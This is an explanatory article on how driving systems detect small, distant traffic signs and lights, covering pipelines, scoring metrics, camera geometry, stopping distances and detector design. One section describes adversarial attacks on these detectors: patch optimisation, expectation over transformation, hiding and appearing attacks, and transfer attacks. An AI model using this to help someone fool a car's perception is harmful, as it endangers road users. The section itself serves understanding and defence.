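# Detecting small, distant objects in driving, and adversarial attacks on that detection

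## How a driving system finds signs and signals, and how it is attacked

Traffic sign recognition software finds and reads road signs in camera images. Traffic light recognition software finds traffic lights and identifies their colours. Carmakers build both into products ranging from a speed-limit icon on the dashboard to driverless taxis. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition at at least thirteen of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States.

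Almost all of this software now uses deep neural networks, programs that learn from labelled example images instead of following hand-written rules. These networks detect small, distant objects less well than large, near ones. They are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters or adds a sign in a calculated way to make the software miss it or report something that is not there. Both weaknesses matter when a car approaches a STOP sign, because it has to detect the sign while it is still far away and covers few pixels.

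### From camera frame to brake

When a car approaches a STOP sign beside a city street at 30 mph, its forward camera captures a series of frames, each a grid of pixels with three colour values per pixel. In the early frames, the sign takes up a very small part of the grid.

Each frame goes to the detector, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. For each candidate object, the detector produces four numbers for the position and size of the box, a probability for every class on the network's list, and in many models an "objectness" score for whether the box holds any object at all (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). One-stage detectors such as YOLO compute all of this in a single fast pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions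 that may hold an object and then classify them, which is slower but usually more accurate. The raw output often contains several overlapping boxes for the same sign, so most detectors drop the duplicates. They also discard every box whose confidence falls below a threshold. If an engineer sets the threshold at 0.5, a STOP sign with a score of 0.55 goes on to the next stage, while one with 0.45 is discarded and the next stage receives no record of it.

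Some systems instead use one network to locate signs and another to classify the cropped image of each sign. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that most published attacks target the classification network. The sign fills most of that network's input, so a successful attack on it is only weak evidence that the attack would work on a distant sign in a full street scene.

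Next, software called a tracker links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory for a short time after the detector misses it, so one missed frame may not matter. A common design uses a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should appear next and corrects the prediction with each new detection. The tracker passes on a list of objects that the car treats as present, which now includes a STOP sign.

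The planner combines this list with the car's position and speed to compute a path for the next few seconds, which here ends at the stop line. A controller turns the path into braking and steering commands. As the car slows, its movement changes the next camera frame, so engineers call the system a closed loop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, built such a system in a simulator, using a planner from Apollo, the open driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, and a speed controller like the one in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system.

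Some products combine the stages. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenPilot's own network takes camera images and handles lane lines, vehicles ahead and the planning of control outputs all at once. This design makes it harder to tell which step failed when the car does the wrong thing.

A traffic light needs extra steps, because finding the lamp is only half the job. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the task as a compound of detection and classification of the light's state. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, which documents the older version 2.0 of the platform, gives the sequence in detail:

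1. The software looks up in a high-definition map whether any lights lie ahead, and projects their mapped positions into the camera image.
2. It picks the camera with the longest focal length that still has all the lights in view, since a light covers more pixels there.
3. It cuts out a region somewhat larger than the predicted position, to allow for errors in the map and in the car's estimate of its own location, and a detector looks for the lights inside it.
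4. Another network gives each light a probability of being red, yellow, green or black (off or uncertain).
5. A final step corrects the result with recent history. It fills in an uncertain reading from a recent certain one, for instance, and changes a yellow that follows a red back to red.

If the detector finds no light in the region, the output is "unknown".

### What different cars do with a sign

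The consequences of an error depend on what the car does with the result, and they are mildest when the car only displays the sign. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires an intelligent speed assistance system to show the driver the speed limit, and either to warn a driver who exceeds it or to try to hold the car's speed to it. According to the motoring site WhichCar, the requirement has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The regulation allows cameras and maps as inputs, but its preamble gives a real numerical sign at the roadside precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This is sensible when the map is out of date, but it also means that a false sign overrides a correct map if the camera software accepts it.

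Other driver assistance systems act on what they detect. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a function that slows a Model S to a halt at lights and stop signs while cruise control or automatic steering is on. The function relies mainly on the forward cameras and uses map data as support, but even the latest maps lack some lights and signs, according to the page. The driver has to press the accelerator to continue, even at many green lights. If the display shows no red stop line at a junction, the car does not slow down, and the driver has to notice that the line is missing.

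A driverless taxi has no driver to notice detection mistakes, so its makers add other sources of information. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, maps every stop sign, kerb and crosswalk in an area before it starts operating there. Its cars also carry lidar, which measures distance and shape with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and works well in rain and fog.

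Driving systems still depend on cameras, because lidar and radar do not detect the colour of a lamp. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* says that the state of a standard traffic light "can only be perceived visually". In its perception handbook, Waymo (2021) assigns signal colours and the recognition of temporary signs to the cameras, particularly at longer distances. Waymo (2026) again lists light colours and road signs as tasks for the cameras in its sixth-generation vehicles.

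Other sensors cannot read the face of a sign, but lidar and a map can help the car catch some errors in sign recognition. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore go too far in holding that other sensors cannot make up for these errors at all. Waymo (2021) describes lidar as a check on a stop sign that the cameras have detected, and a permanent stop sign that the cameras miss is still on the map. But a map cannot show the current colour of a light or a temporary sign that a road crew put up this morning, so the car relies almost entirely on the camera image for those.

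### Scoring a detector

Counting a detector's errors on small objects requires a test of whether each box is in the right place. Researchers use intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a STOP sign fills 20 × 20 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size five pixels too far right. The boxes share 15 × 20 = 300 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 300 = 500, so the IoU is 0.6. A common rule accepts 0.5 or more as a match. If the box is also five pixels too low, the overlap shrinks to 225 pixels and the IoU to 0.39, so the detection counts as an error, although a person would say the box was on the sign. On a sign of 200 × 200 pixels, the same shift right and down would leave the IoU at 0.91.

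Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold. The table shows a hypothetical example in which a detector draws five boxes on test images containing four real STOP signs. It ranks the boxes by confidence and, for each box, gives the precision and recall when the threshold keeps only that box and those ranked above it.

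| Confidence of the box | Matches a real sign? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the detector has perfect precision but misses half the signs. At 0.5, it finds three of the four and raises one false alarm. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall as a score from 0 to 1, without requiring a choice of threshold. Here each newly found sign adds a quarter of recall, at precisions of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75. The sign that the detector never finds adds nothing, so AP = 0.25 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) ≈ 0.69.

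Papers often report mean AP (mAP) but do not all define it the same way. Chen and colleagues use mAP@50, which accepts any match with an IoU of at least 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues use mAP to mean an average over several IoU thresholds, which is a harder test for a small box that is slightly out of place.

Attack studies usually report a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of frames, or of whole test runs, in which an attack has its intended effect. The benign detection rate is the share of frames in which the detector finds the same object when it is unaltered. Readers need both numbers because an attack that appears to hide a sign at 40 metres has had no effect if the detector already misses the unaltered sign at that distance.

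### Attacks on the detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a network gives the wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that alterations too faint for people to notice could change a network's answer almost at will. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the alteration as small but "intentionally worst-case". It differs from rain, blur or sensor noise because someone designs it to cause an error.

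The attacker starts from an image x and looks for an image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′) while keeping the difference ‖x′ − x‖ below a limit ε. Here P(y | x′) is the probability that the network assigns to a wrong class y. An attacker with access to the network can compute whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases this probability, change the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeat.

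An attacker at the roadside cannot edit pixels inside a car's computer, but can place a printed pattern in front of its camera. A patch is a pattern of this kind, confined to one area and optimised to mislead a detector. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the idea on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, and dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the patch lay next to the banana.

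A printed pattern also has to work from different views, and early adversarial examples often failed when the camera moved or the light changed. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. The attacker maximises the average of log P(y | t(x′)) over random transformations t, instead of its value for one fixed view. The team's 3D-printed turtle was classified as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and as a turtle in only 2. They also found that covering a wider range of conditions generally requires more visible changes to the object. These larger changes are hard to avoid in an attack on a moving car, because the car passes through every distance from far to near.

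Attacks on detectors have different goals. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses two terms that are still in use, hiding attacks and appearing attacks. A hiding attack stops a detector from reporting a real object. It works when either the confidence of the box or the score for the correct class drops below its threshold. An appearing attack makes a detector report an object that is not there by pushing a score above the threshold. An attacker may also leave a sign detectable and change only how the software reads it, so that it mistakes one speed limit for another.

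Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its internal weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the pattern on a different model and tries it on the target, hoping that both share the same flaw. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that they often do. Wang and colleagues treat transfer as the realistic case for cars on sale, because carmakers keep their models closed and there is no general method for reconstructing them. Transfer attacks are also harder. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a phone app they had not designed it for, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image.

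Distance should make it harder to attack a sign with a patch, because the patch fills almost none of the image, but it also makes the detector less confident. If an untouched sign scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.5, the attacker needs to lower the score only slightly. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger. Even an attack that reliably fools the detector in single frames must still get past the tracker, the planner and the brakes to change the car's behaviour. Wang and colleagues complained in 2023 that studies of attacks on road objects had mostly stopped at counting misdetected frames.

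## Distance, pixels and stopping distance

A sign that is twice as far away covers half as many pixels across. This follows from the pinhole model, which treats a camera as a box with a tiny hole at the front and an image sensor at the back. Light from the two edges of a sign travels in straight lines through the hole and forms two triangles of the same shape, one outside the box and one inside. The outer triangle has the sign's real size L as its base and the distance D as its height. The inner triangle has the size of the image s as its base and the focal length f, the distance from the hole to the sensor, as its height. The ratios of base to height are equal, so s/f = L/D, or

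s = fL/D.

If f is in pixels, s is too. The frame width and angle of view determine f. For a camera with a frame 1,920 pixels wide and a 60° view, half the frame, 960 pixels, spans 30°, so f = 960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,660 pixels.

This camera is hypothetical, and real cameras vary widely. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use a focal length of 25 mm, which they describe as common in systems such as Apollo. Dividing the focal length by the width of one sensor pixel converts it to pixels. If each pixel were 3 micrometres wide, 25 mm would be about 8,300 pixels, five times the focal length of the example camera, and a frame 1,920 pixels wide would cover only 13° horizontally.

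### Signs and lamps in pixels

The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US Federal Highway Administration's manual for signs and signals, sets a minimum STOP sign size of 30 × 30 inches (0.76 m) on a single-lane road and 36 × 36 inches (0.91 m) on a multi-lane road. Oversized STOP signs measure 48 × 48 inches (1.22 m). An older edition, *Regulatory Signs*, gives the ordinary size as 750 mm, so 0.75 m is a fair value for L.

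The lamps in a traffic light are much smaller. WisDOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, Wisconsin's version of the signal rules, requires 12-inch (0.3 m) lamps in nearly all new signals. It allows 8-inch lamps in a few cases, such as a signal close to the stop line on a slow road.

The table gives the width in pixels of a 0.75 m sign and a 0.3 m lamp. The full frame and the 640-pixel frame both have a 60° view.

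| Distance | Sign, full frame | Sign, frame shrunk to 640 pixels | Sign, full frame with a 30° lens | Lamp, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 50 | 17 | 107 | 20 |
| 50 m | 25 | 8 | 54 | 10 |
| 100 m | 12 | 4 | 27 | 5 |
| 150 m | 8 | 3 | 18 | 3 |

Researchers usually call an object small if it covers fewer than 32 × 32 pixels. This convention comes from COCO, a widely used collection of labelled test images. On the example camera, the STOP sign counts as small beyond 39 m.

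Many detectors take a smaller image than the camera produces, to reduce computation. Shrinking the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels divides f, and therefore every width in the image, by three. The sign then counts as a small object beyond 13 m. Enlarging the image again does not recover the detail lost when neighbouring pixels were merged. Software can avoid this loss by cropping a region from the full frame, as Apollo does around the expected position of a traffic light, but it then needs an estimate of where the object is.

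A telephoto lens with a 30° view raises f to about 3,580 pixels and makes the sign a little more than twice as wide in the image, but the sign leaves the frame sooner. A sign 4 m to the side of the camera's line of travel leaves the 60° frame when it is about 7 m ahead and the 30° frame when it is about 15 m ahead. A car that relied on the telephoto camera alone would also miss signs on a side street as it turned, which is one reason to carry several cameras with different lenses.

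### How soon the car must see the sign

How many pixels the car needs to work with depends on how far away it must start to react. During the delay t between the moment the sign becomes detectable and the moment the brakes act, a car at speed v travels a distance vt. Braking at a constant deceleration a then takes v/a seconds. The average speed over that time is v/2, so the car covers another v²/2a. The stopping distance is

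d = vt + v²/2a.

Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

A delay of 0.5 s is a reasonable assumption for an automated system. It has to cover the detector, the tracker, the planner and the build-up of brake pressure. Wang and colleagues take a setting from Apollo in which the tracker waits for four detections in a row before it accepts an object. At 20 frames per second, this wait takes up about 0.2 s of the delay.

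American road designers set the deceleration a at 11.2 ft/s², which FHWA's *Elements of Design* converts to 3.4 m/s². This is a controlled braking rate. According to TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, a page of the Texas road design rules, about 90% of drivers brake harder than this, and drivers can keep control of the steering at such rates on a wet road. Wang and colleagues use 3.4 m/s² as the safe deceleration of their simulated car and 6 m/s² as its maximum. Most real cars can brake at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) or more in an emergency, according to FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*.

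The next table combines the two formulas. The last three columns show how many pixels wide the 0.75 m sign is when the car has just enough room to stop.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Full frame | 640-pixel frame | 30° lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 44 m | 28 | 9 | 61 |
| 35 mph | 6 m/s² | 28 m | 44 | 15 | 95 |
| 65 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 139 m | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| 65 mph | 6 m/s² | 85 m | 15 | 5 | 32 |

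At 35 mph, a car that uses the full frame can miss the sign while it is tiny and still stop gently if it detects the sign at about 28 pixels, or stop hard if it detects it at 44 pixels. Wang and colleagues' braking distances allow even later detection. They are around 15 m at 30 mph and around 20 m at 35 mph, which is what v²/2a gives at 6 m/s² with no delay. At those distances, the sign is 83 and 62 pixels wide, so it is no longer a small object. An ordinary weakness on small objects should therefore seldom make a car run a STOP sign on a dry city street, unless the software shrinks the frame.

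At 65 mph no margin is left, because the sign is 9 pixels wide when gentle braking has to begin. Few STOP signs face traffic at that speed (Wang and colleagues take 25 to 35 mph as the common range for roads with STOP signs), but temporary signs at roadworks can. Larger signs on fast roads partly make up for this. A speed limit sign on a freeway is at least 48 × 60 inches under the FHWA manual, and at 139 m it covers about 15 × 18 pixels. The software has to tell the digits apart, and they cover only part of that area.

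Bad weather removes the margin for stopping in town as well. FHWA gives decelerations of 0.22 g on snow and 0.15 g on ice. With the same half-second delay, a car at 35 mph then needs about 65 m to stop on snow and 91 m on ice. The sign is only 19 pixels wide at 65 m and 14 pixels wide at 91 m.

A human driver also needs more room than the software does. American design rules allow 2.5 s for a driver to notice something and react, although FHWA puts normal reaction times at 0.75 to 1.5 s. With a 2.5 s reaction time and a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², the official stopping distance is 250 feet (76 m) at 35 mph and 645 feet (197 m) at 65 mph. These distances matter for driver assistance systems that rely on the driver to catch a missed sign. At 76 m, the sign is 16 pixels wide in the full frame, so a driver who waits to see whether the system will detect it at 28 pixels is already closer to the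 sign than the official stopping distance for 35 mph.

### Traffic lights are farther away than the stop line

A STOP sign stands near the place where the car has to stop, but the main lamps of a traffic light are usually on the far side of the junction. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state's version of the federal manual, generally requires them to be 40 to 180 feet (12 to 55 m) beyond the stop line. A car 44 m from the line is therefore 56 to 99 m from the lamp, which appears 5 to 9 pixels wide on the example camera. At 65 mph with gentle braking, the lamp is about 3 pixels wide when the car must begin to slow. The lamp is often a small object in the image even when the car is waiting at the line, because a 0.3 m lamp is less than 32 pixels wide beyond 16 m.

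A traffic light's housing is easier to find than its lit lamp, although only the lit lamp shows the colour. The housing holds three 12-inch lamps in a column, so it is at least 0.9 m tall, or about 15 pixels at 100 m.

The rules for human drivers require signals to be visible from even farther away. Caltrans lists a minimum sight distance to a signal of 325 feet (99 m) at 35 mph and 715 feet (218 m) at 60 mph, measured to the stop line. These distances are longer than the stopping distances because they leave room for a queue of waiting cars. Including the gap between the stop line and the lamp, the lamp would appear 3 to 4 pixels wide to a camera at the 35 mph sight distance and about 2 pixels wide at the 60 mph distance.

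Early detection is also less conclusive for a light than for a sign, because the light can change at any moment. The minimum length of the yellow phase shows how late the light can change and still leave a car room to stop. Caltrans calculates this minimum by dividing the stopping distance by the speed, assuming a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 10 ft/s² (3.0 m/s²). At 35 mph, the stopping distance is 56 m and the minimum yellow is 3.6 s. If the light turns yellow when the car is 56 m from the line, the software has to recognise the change on a lamp 68 to 111 m away and only 4 to 7 pixels wide.

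### Most frames show a small sign

The same geometry determines how often the camera records the sign at each size. Suppose the car drives at a constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second. The car moves v/η metres between frames, so a stretch of road of length ΔD yields ηΔD/v frames. From D = fL/s, a small change Δs in the sign's size corresponds to a stretch ΔD = fLΔs/s². The number of frames per pixel of size is therefore

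n(s) = ηfL / (vs²).

As a car approaches the sign at constant speed, its camera records about four times as many frames with the sign about 10 pixels wide as with it about 20 pixels wide, and a hundred times as many as with it about 100 pixels wide. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the camera records 167 frames while the 0.75 m sign grows from 10 pixels wide at 125 m to 100 pixels wide at 12.5 m. The sign is under 20 pixels wide in 93 of these frames, between 20 and 32 pixels in 35, and over 32 pixels in only 39.

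Wang and colleagues derived this relation and compared it with 30 simulated drives towards a STOP sign at 25 mph. The distribution of sizes in the simulator resembled the 1/s² curve. (They drew the curve for an object size L of 1.5, apparently in metres. This is larger than any standard American STOP sign, but L only scales the curve.) Earlier attacks had treated all sizes in a range as equally common, and Wang and colleagues used the corrected distribution to design a stronger attack.

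This result also means that a detection rate averaged over a whole approach mostly reflects the distant frames, where a miss often has the least effect. A detector that misses every sign under 20 pixels and finds every larger one would find the sign in only 44% of the 167 frames of this approach. But it would find the sign in every frame once the car is within 62 m, and a car at 30 mph needs only 33 m to stop gently.

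The formula assumes constant speed. A car that brakes steadily to a halt takes twice as long to cover the final stretch as it would without braking, so it records twice as many frames there. These extra frames show the sign at its largest, but they come after the decision to stop.

### What the pinhole model leaves out

The formula gives the number of pixels an object covers, but some of those pixels may carry little information, for example because of blur. When the car hits a bump and the camera rotates, the whole image slides across the sensor. A rotation of 10° per second during a 10-millisecond exposure smears the example camera's image by about 3 pixels. That is hardly visible on a sign 100 pixels wide, but it is a quarter of the width of a sign at 100 m. A telephoto lens does not help with this, because it enlarges the smear as much as the sign.

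Compression similarly degrades small objects more than large ones. JPEG, a common image format, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block. A distant sign may occupy only two or three blocks, and much of what distinguishes it is fine detail. This affects detectors trained or tested on compressed recordings, even if the car's camera sends uncompressed frames to its software.

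The camera also has to capture very bright and very dark parts of a scene with one exposure. At night, a setting that reveals the road can overexpose a red lamp until its centre looks white, leaving little red around the edge if the lamp is only 5 pixels wide. Low sun can also shine into an unlit lamp and make it look lit, which engineers call a sun phantom. WisDOT recommends visors over the lamps to reduce this effect, and dark backplates behind signals on faster roads to increase their contrast with the sky.

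Some LED lamps also flicker, switching on and off too fast for people to notice. If a lamp pulses 100 times a second, each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, and a 1-millisecond exposure in bright sunshine can fall entirely within the dark part. The signal then appears unlit in the frame, however close the car is. A longer exposure captures the light but increases the blur.

In uniform haze or fog, the contrast between an object and the sky behind it shrinks with distance D by the factor e^(−βD), where β measures how thick the haze is. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 500 m, a sign keeps 74% of its contrast at 50 m but only 43% at 139 m, where a car at 65 mph has to start braking. A longer lens would give the sign more pixels but would not restore its contrast.

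## Why detectors miss small objects, and what helps

At 100 m, a STOP sign is about 12 pixels wide in the example camera's image. A person would probably spot it, but a detector often misses it, partly because its layers reduce those 12 pixels to one or two cells of a coarse grid, and partly because it had little training on signs that small.

### Coarse grids

A detector passes the image through layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes such as an octagon. Each layer outputs a grid of cells, and the grids become coarser in later layers to save computation. The stride of a layer is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring cells of its grid. YOLOv10n, a small one-stage detector, takes a 640 × 640 pixel image and predicts boxes from grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone,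 Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). These grids have strides of 8, 16 and 32.

The table gives the width of the 0.75 m sign in cells, for a detector that takes the example camera's full frame as input. It includes a stride of 4, although most standard detectors do not produce output at that stride.

| Distance | Width in pixels | Cells at stride 4 | Stride 8 | Stride 16 | Stride 32 |
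|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 44 m | 28 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 15 m | 83 | 21 | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

Each feature-map cell draws on a patch of the image wider than its stride, so even a tiny stop sign affects the cell's values. But the same few values also have to describe the pole, the foliage and the wall behind the sign, and the sign covers too few cells for its octagonal shape to stand out. According to *SDD-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting drones from the ground, an 8-pixel object shrinks to a single cell at stride 8, which is too little to place a box reliably.

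In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on VisDrone, a collection of street scenes photographed from drones, and the detectors found almost nothing smaller than about 6 input pixels. If the same limit held for road signs, a detector using the example camera would miss the STOP sign beyond about 210 m in the full frame, or beyond 70 m if the software shrank the frame to 640 pixels. The 70 m limit is shorter than the 139 m a car at 65 mph needs to stop gently.

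Low resolution only partly explains why detectors miss small objects. When Becker and colleagues halved the resolution of large objects, recall fell by only 0.03. Recall for objects that were small to begin with was 0.09 lower than for the degraded large objects at the same apparent size, probably because small objects in drone images are often crowded together or partly hidden. Distant road signs may have a similar problem, since a longer line of sight leaves more room for vans and branches to block the view, and higher resolution would not fix that.

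### Too few matches in training

During training, the network proposes candidate boxes at every cell, and the training software labels each one as a sign or background, a step called label assignment. Many detectors start from anchors, preset boxes of several shapes centred on each cell. YOLOv5 has three per cell, as *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes. In Faster R-CNN's region-proposal stage, an anchor usually counts as a match if its IoU with a real object is at least 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every object is below 0.3. The software ignores anchors in between, except that an object's best anchor still counts as a match if its IoU is at least 0.3.

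Suppose a 12-pixel sign has its centre midway between the cells of a stride-8 grid, and every cell has an anchor the same size as the sign. The nearest anchors are 4 pixels off in both directions. Each shares 8 × 8 = 64 pixels with the sign, and the two boxes together cover 224 pixels, so the IoU is 0.29. The software therefore labels every anchor as background, and this example trains the network to predict no sign. With the same offset, a 96-pixel anchor on a 96-pixel sign has an IoU of 0.85 and counts as a match.

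*A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined AI-TOD, a set of aerial photographs whose objects average 12.8 pixels across. The usual rule for matching anchors to objects gave each object fewer than one anchor on average, so some objects had none.

Newer detectors often use no anchors and instead take an object's training candidates from the grid cells whose centres fall inside its box. A distant 12-pixel sign contains one to four such centres at stride 8, while a nearby 96-pixel sign contains 36 even at stride 16. Unless the software caps the number of candidates per object, the nearby sign contributes far more to each training step.

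### How IoU punishes small boxes

An error of a few pixels reduces IoU far more for a small box than for a large one. This affects label assignment, the final scoring, and two other steps in a detector.

Small boxes only a few pixels apart may barely overlap, which causes problems in both duplicate removal and training. To remove duplicates, the software keeps the box with the highest score and drops others whose overlap with it, measured as intersection over union (IoU), exceeds a set threshold. Two boxes on the same tiny sign may overlap too little for this rule, so both survive and one becomes a false alarm. In training, some detectors use IoU as part of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If the predicted box and the true box do not touch, the IoU is zero however far apart they are, so it gives no indication of which way to move the predicted box. On a tiny sign, an error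 of a few pixels is enough to cause this.

If a car only has to detect that there is a STOP sign ahead, a box two pixels off is usually good enough. Some of the gap in AP between small and large objects therefore reflects the strictness of IoU rather than a danger on the road. The box matters more if the software estimates distance from its height, as *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) did to label objects beyond the range of lidar. If a sign 100 m away is 12 pixels tall, a 13-pixel box puts it at 92 m.

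### Poor examples and low scores

Small objects are not necessarily rare in driving recordings, because a camera takes most of its frames of a sign from far away. In TruckDrive, the highway dataset that Ewen and colleagues used, objects are about equally common at all ranges. But nearby objects and background fill almost all the pixels, so they make up most of what the network processes.

Small objects are also hard to label reliably. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, describes traffic light images in which some lights are so small or unclear that people have trouble recognising them too. One frame contains 45 lights. An annotator who has to label the colour of every light will sometimes guess, and a network trained on those guesses may learn patterns that mean little. If the annotator skips the hard ones, the training software treats those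 lights as background.

All of this tends to lower the confidence of small detections. YOLOv5, for example, trains its objectness score to match the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. If the score matched the IoU exactly, a box shifted two pixels both horizontally and vertically would score 0.88 on a 64-pixel sign and 0.53 on a 12-pixel sign. With a threshold of 0.5, a little haze could make the detector miss the smaller sign. Engineers can lower the threshold, but then a car at 65 mph may brake because the detector mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign.

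### Finer grids

The most direct way to fix a coarse grid is to predict boxes from a finer one. Fine grids come from early layers, which keep detail but respond mainly to simple edges. A feature pyramid therefore enlarges the later layers' output and merges it with the early layers' output, so each fine cell also carries information about shapes. Most current detectors have such a pyramid, and its finest grid usually has a stride of 8 pixels.

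Adding an output layer at stride 4 doubles the number of cells across each object. *YOLO12-MambaScan* (2026) reports a 23.4% higher small-object score on VisDrone with 18.7% more computation. Its new layer also contains extra filters, so the finer grid does not account for the whole gain. *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (2025) also credits a dedicated small-object layer with part of its model's lead over standard YOLO models on TT100K, a set of street images with labelled traffic signs.

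According to *LAF-YOLOv10*, a stride-4 layer mainly helps with objects between 6 and 16 pixels wide, because a 4 × 4 pixel object has almost no texture to recognise. In the example camera's full frame, a STOP sign is 6 to 16 pixels wide when it is between about 210 and 80 m away, which is the range where a car at 65 mph needs help detecting it.

The extra cells also create more chances for false alarms. At 640 × 640 pixels, the three usual grids have 8,400 cells in total, and the stride-4 grid adds 25,600. *LAF-YOLOv10* offsets some of the added computation by dropping the stride-32 layer. That makes sense for a drone, from which everything looks small, but a car also has to detect nearby vehicles that can fill half the image.

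### More input pixels, or tiles

Feeding the detector a larger image is simpler. When Becker and colleagues trained and ran YOLOv10s, which is somewhat larger than YOLOv10n, at 2,048 pixels instead of 1,280, its AP on VisDrone rose from 0.337 to 0.385. The six other YOLO models that they could train at both sizes gained between 0.038 and 0.053. Using a bigger network was less efficient, since YOLOv10m at 1,280 pixels needed slightly more computation than YOLOv10s at 2,048 and its AP was 0.017 lower.

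A typical VisDrone image is only about 1,360 pixels long, so at 2,048 pixels the software was mostly enlarging the images. This added no detail, but it spread each object over more grid cells. This is fairly good evidence that the coarse grid itself causes misses, separately from any lack of detail in the image.

Computation grows with the square of the image width, so going from 1,280 to 2,048 pixels multiplies it by about 2.6. On a powerful graphics card, YOLOv10s still took only 10 milliseconds per image at 2,048 pixels, but cheap vehicle hardware can be too slow. The chip in *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* performs at most 2 trillion operations per second, so the 128 billion operations for one such image would take at least 64 milliseconds, more than the 40 milliseconds available per image at 25 frames per second.

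Engineers can also cut the image into overlapping tiles, run the detector on each at full detail and merge the results. The best-known version is SAHI (slicing-aided hyper inference). Its reported gains are large, but Becker and colleagues point out that most studies compare it with a single pass over a shrunken image, whose lower resolution also hurts detection. In their comparison on VisDrone, standard SAHI scored 0.315 with YOLOv10s, less than a single pass at 1,280 pixels.

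Tiles cause errors at their seams. If a seam cuts a sign in two, one tile may produce a box around a fragment while its neighbour produces a box around the whole sign. If the two boxes have an IoU of, say, 0.41 and the threshold for treating boxes as duplicates is 0.5, the detector keeps both, and the fragment counts as a false alarm. Becker and colleagues therefore developed SCAHI, which combines the raw predictions of all tiles before selecting any boxes and gives little weight to predictions near a seam. The table shows their results for YOLOv10s on VisDrone images held back for a final test.

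| Input | AP | Billion operations per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image at 2,048 pixels | 0.335 | 128 | 10 ms |
| Whole image at 2,560 pixels | 0.340 | 203 | 14 ms |
| 2,048 pixels plus tiles, finished boxes merged | 0.333 | 562 | 51 ms |
| 2,048 pixels plus tiles, merged with refined SCAHI | 0.353 | 562 | 77 ms |

Tiles did much better on DOTA, a set of aerial images several thousand pixels wide, which were too large to train on whole. Tiles with SCAHI beat the best single pass at 2,048 pixels by 0.043 to 0.056. The DOTA score counts any match with an IoU of at least 0.5, so it is not comparable with the table. A driving camera with a frame 1,920 pixels wide is closer to the VisDrone case, so a single pass over the full frame is probably better.

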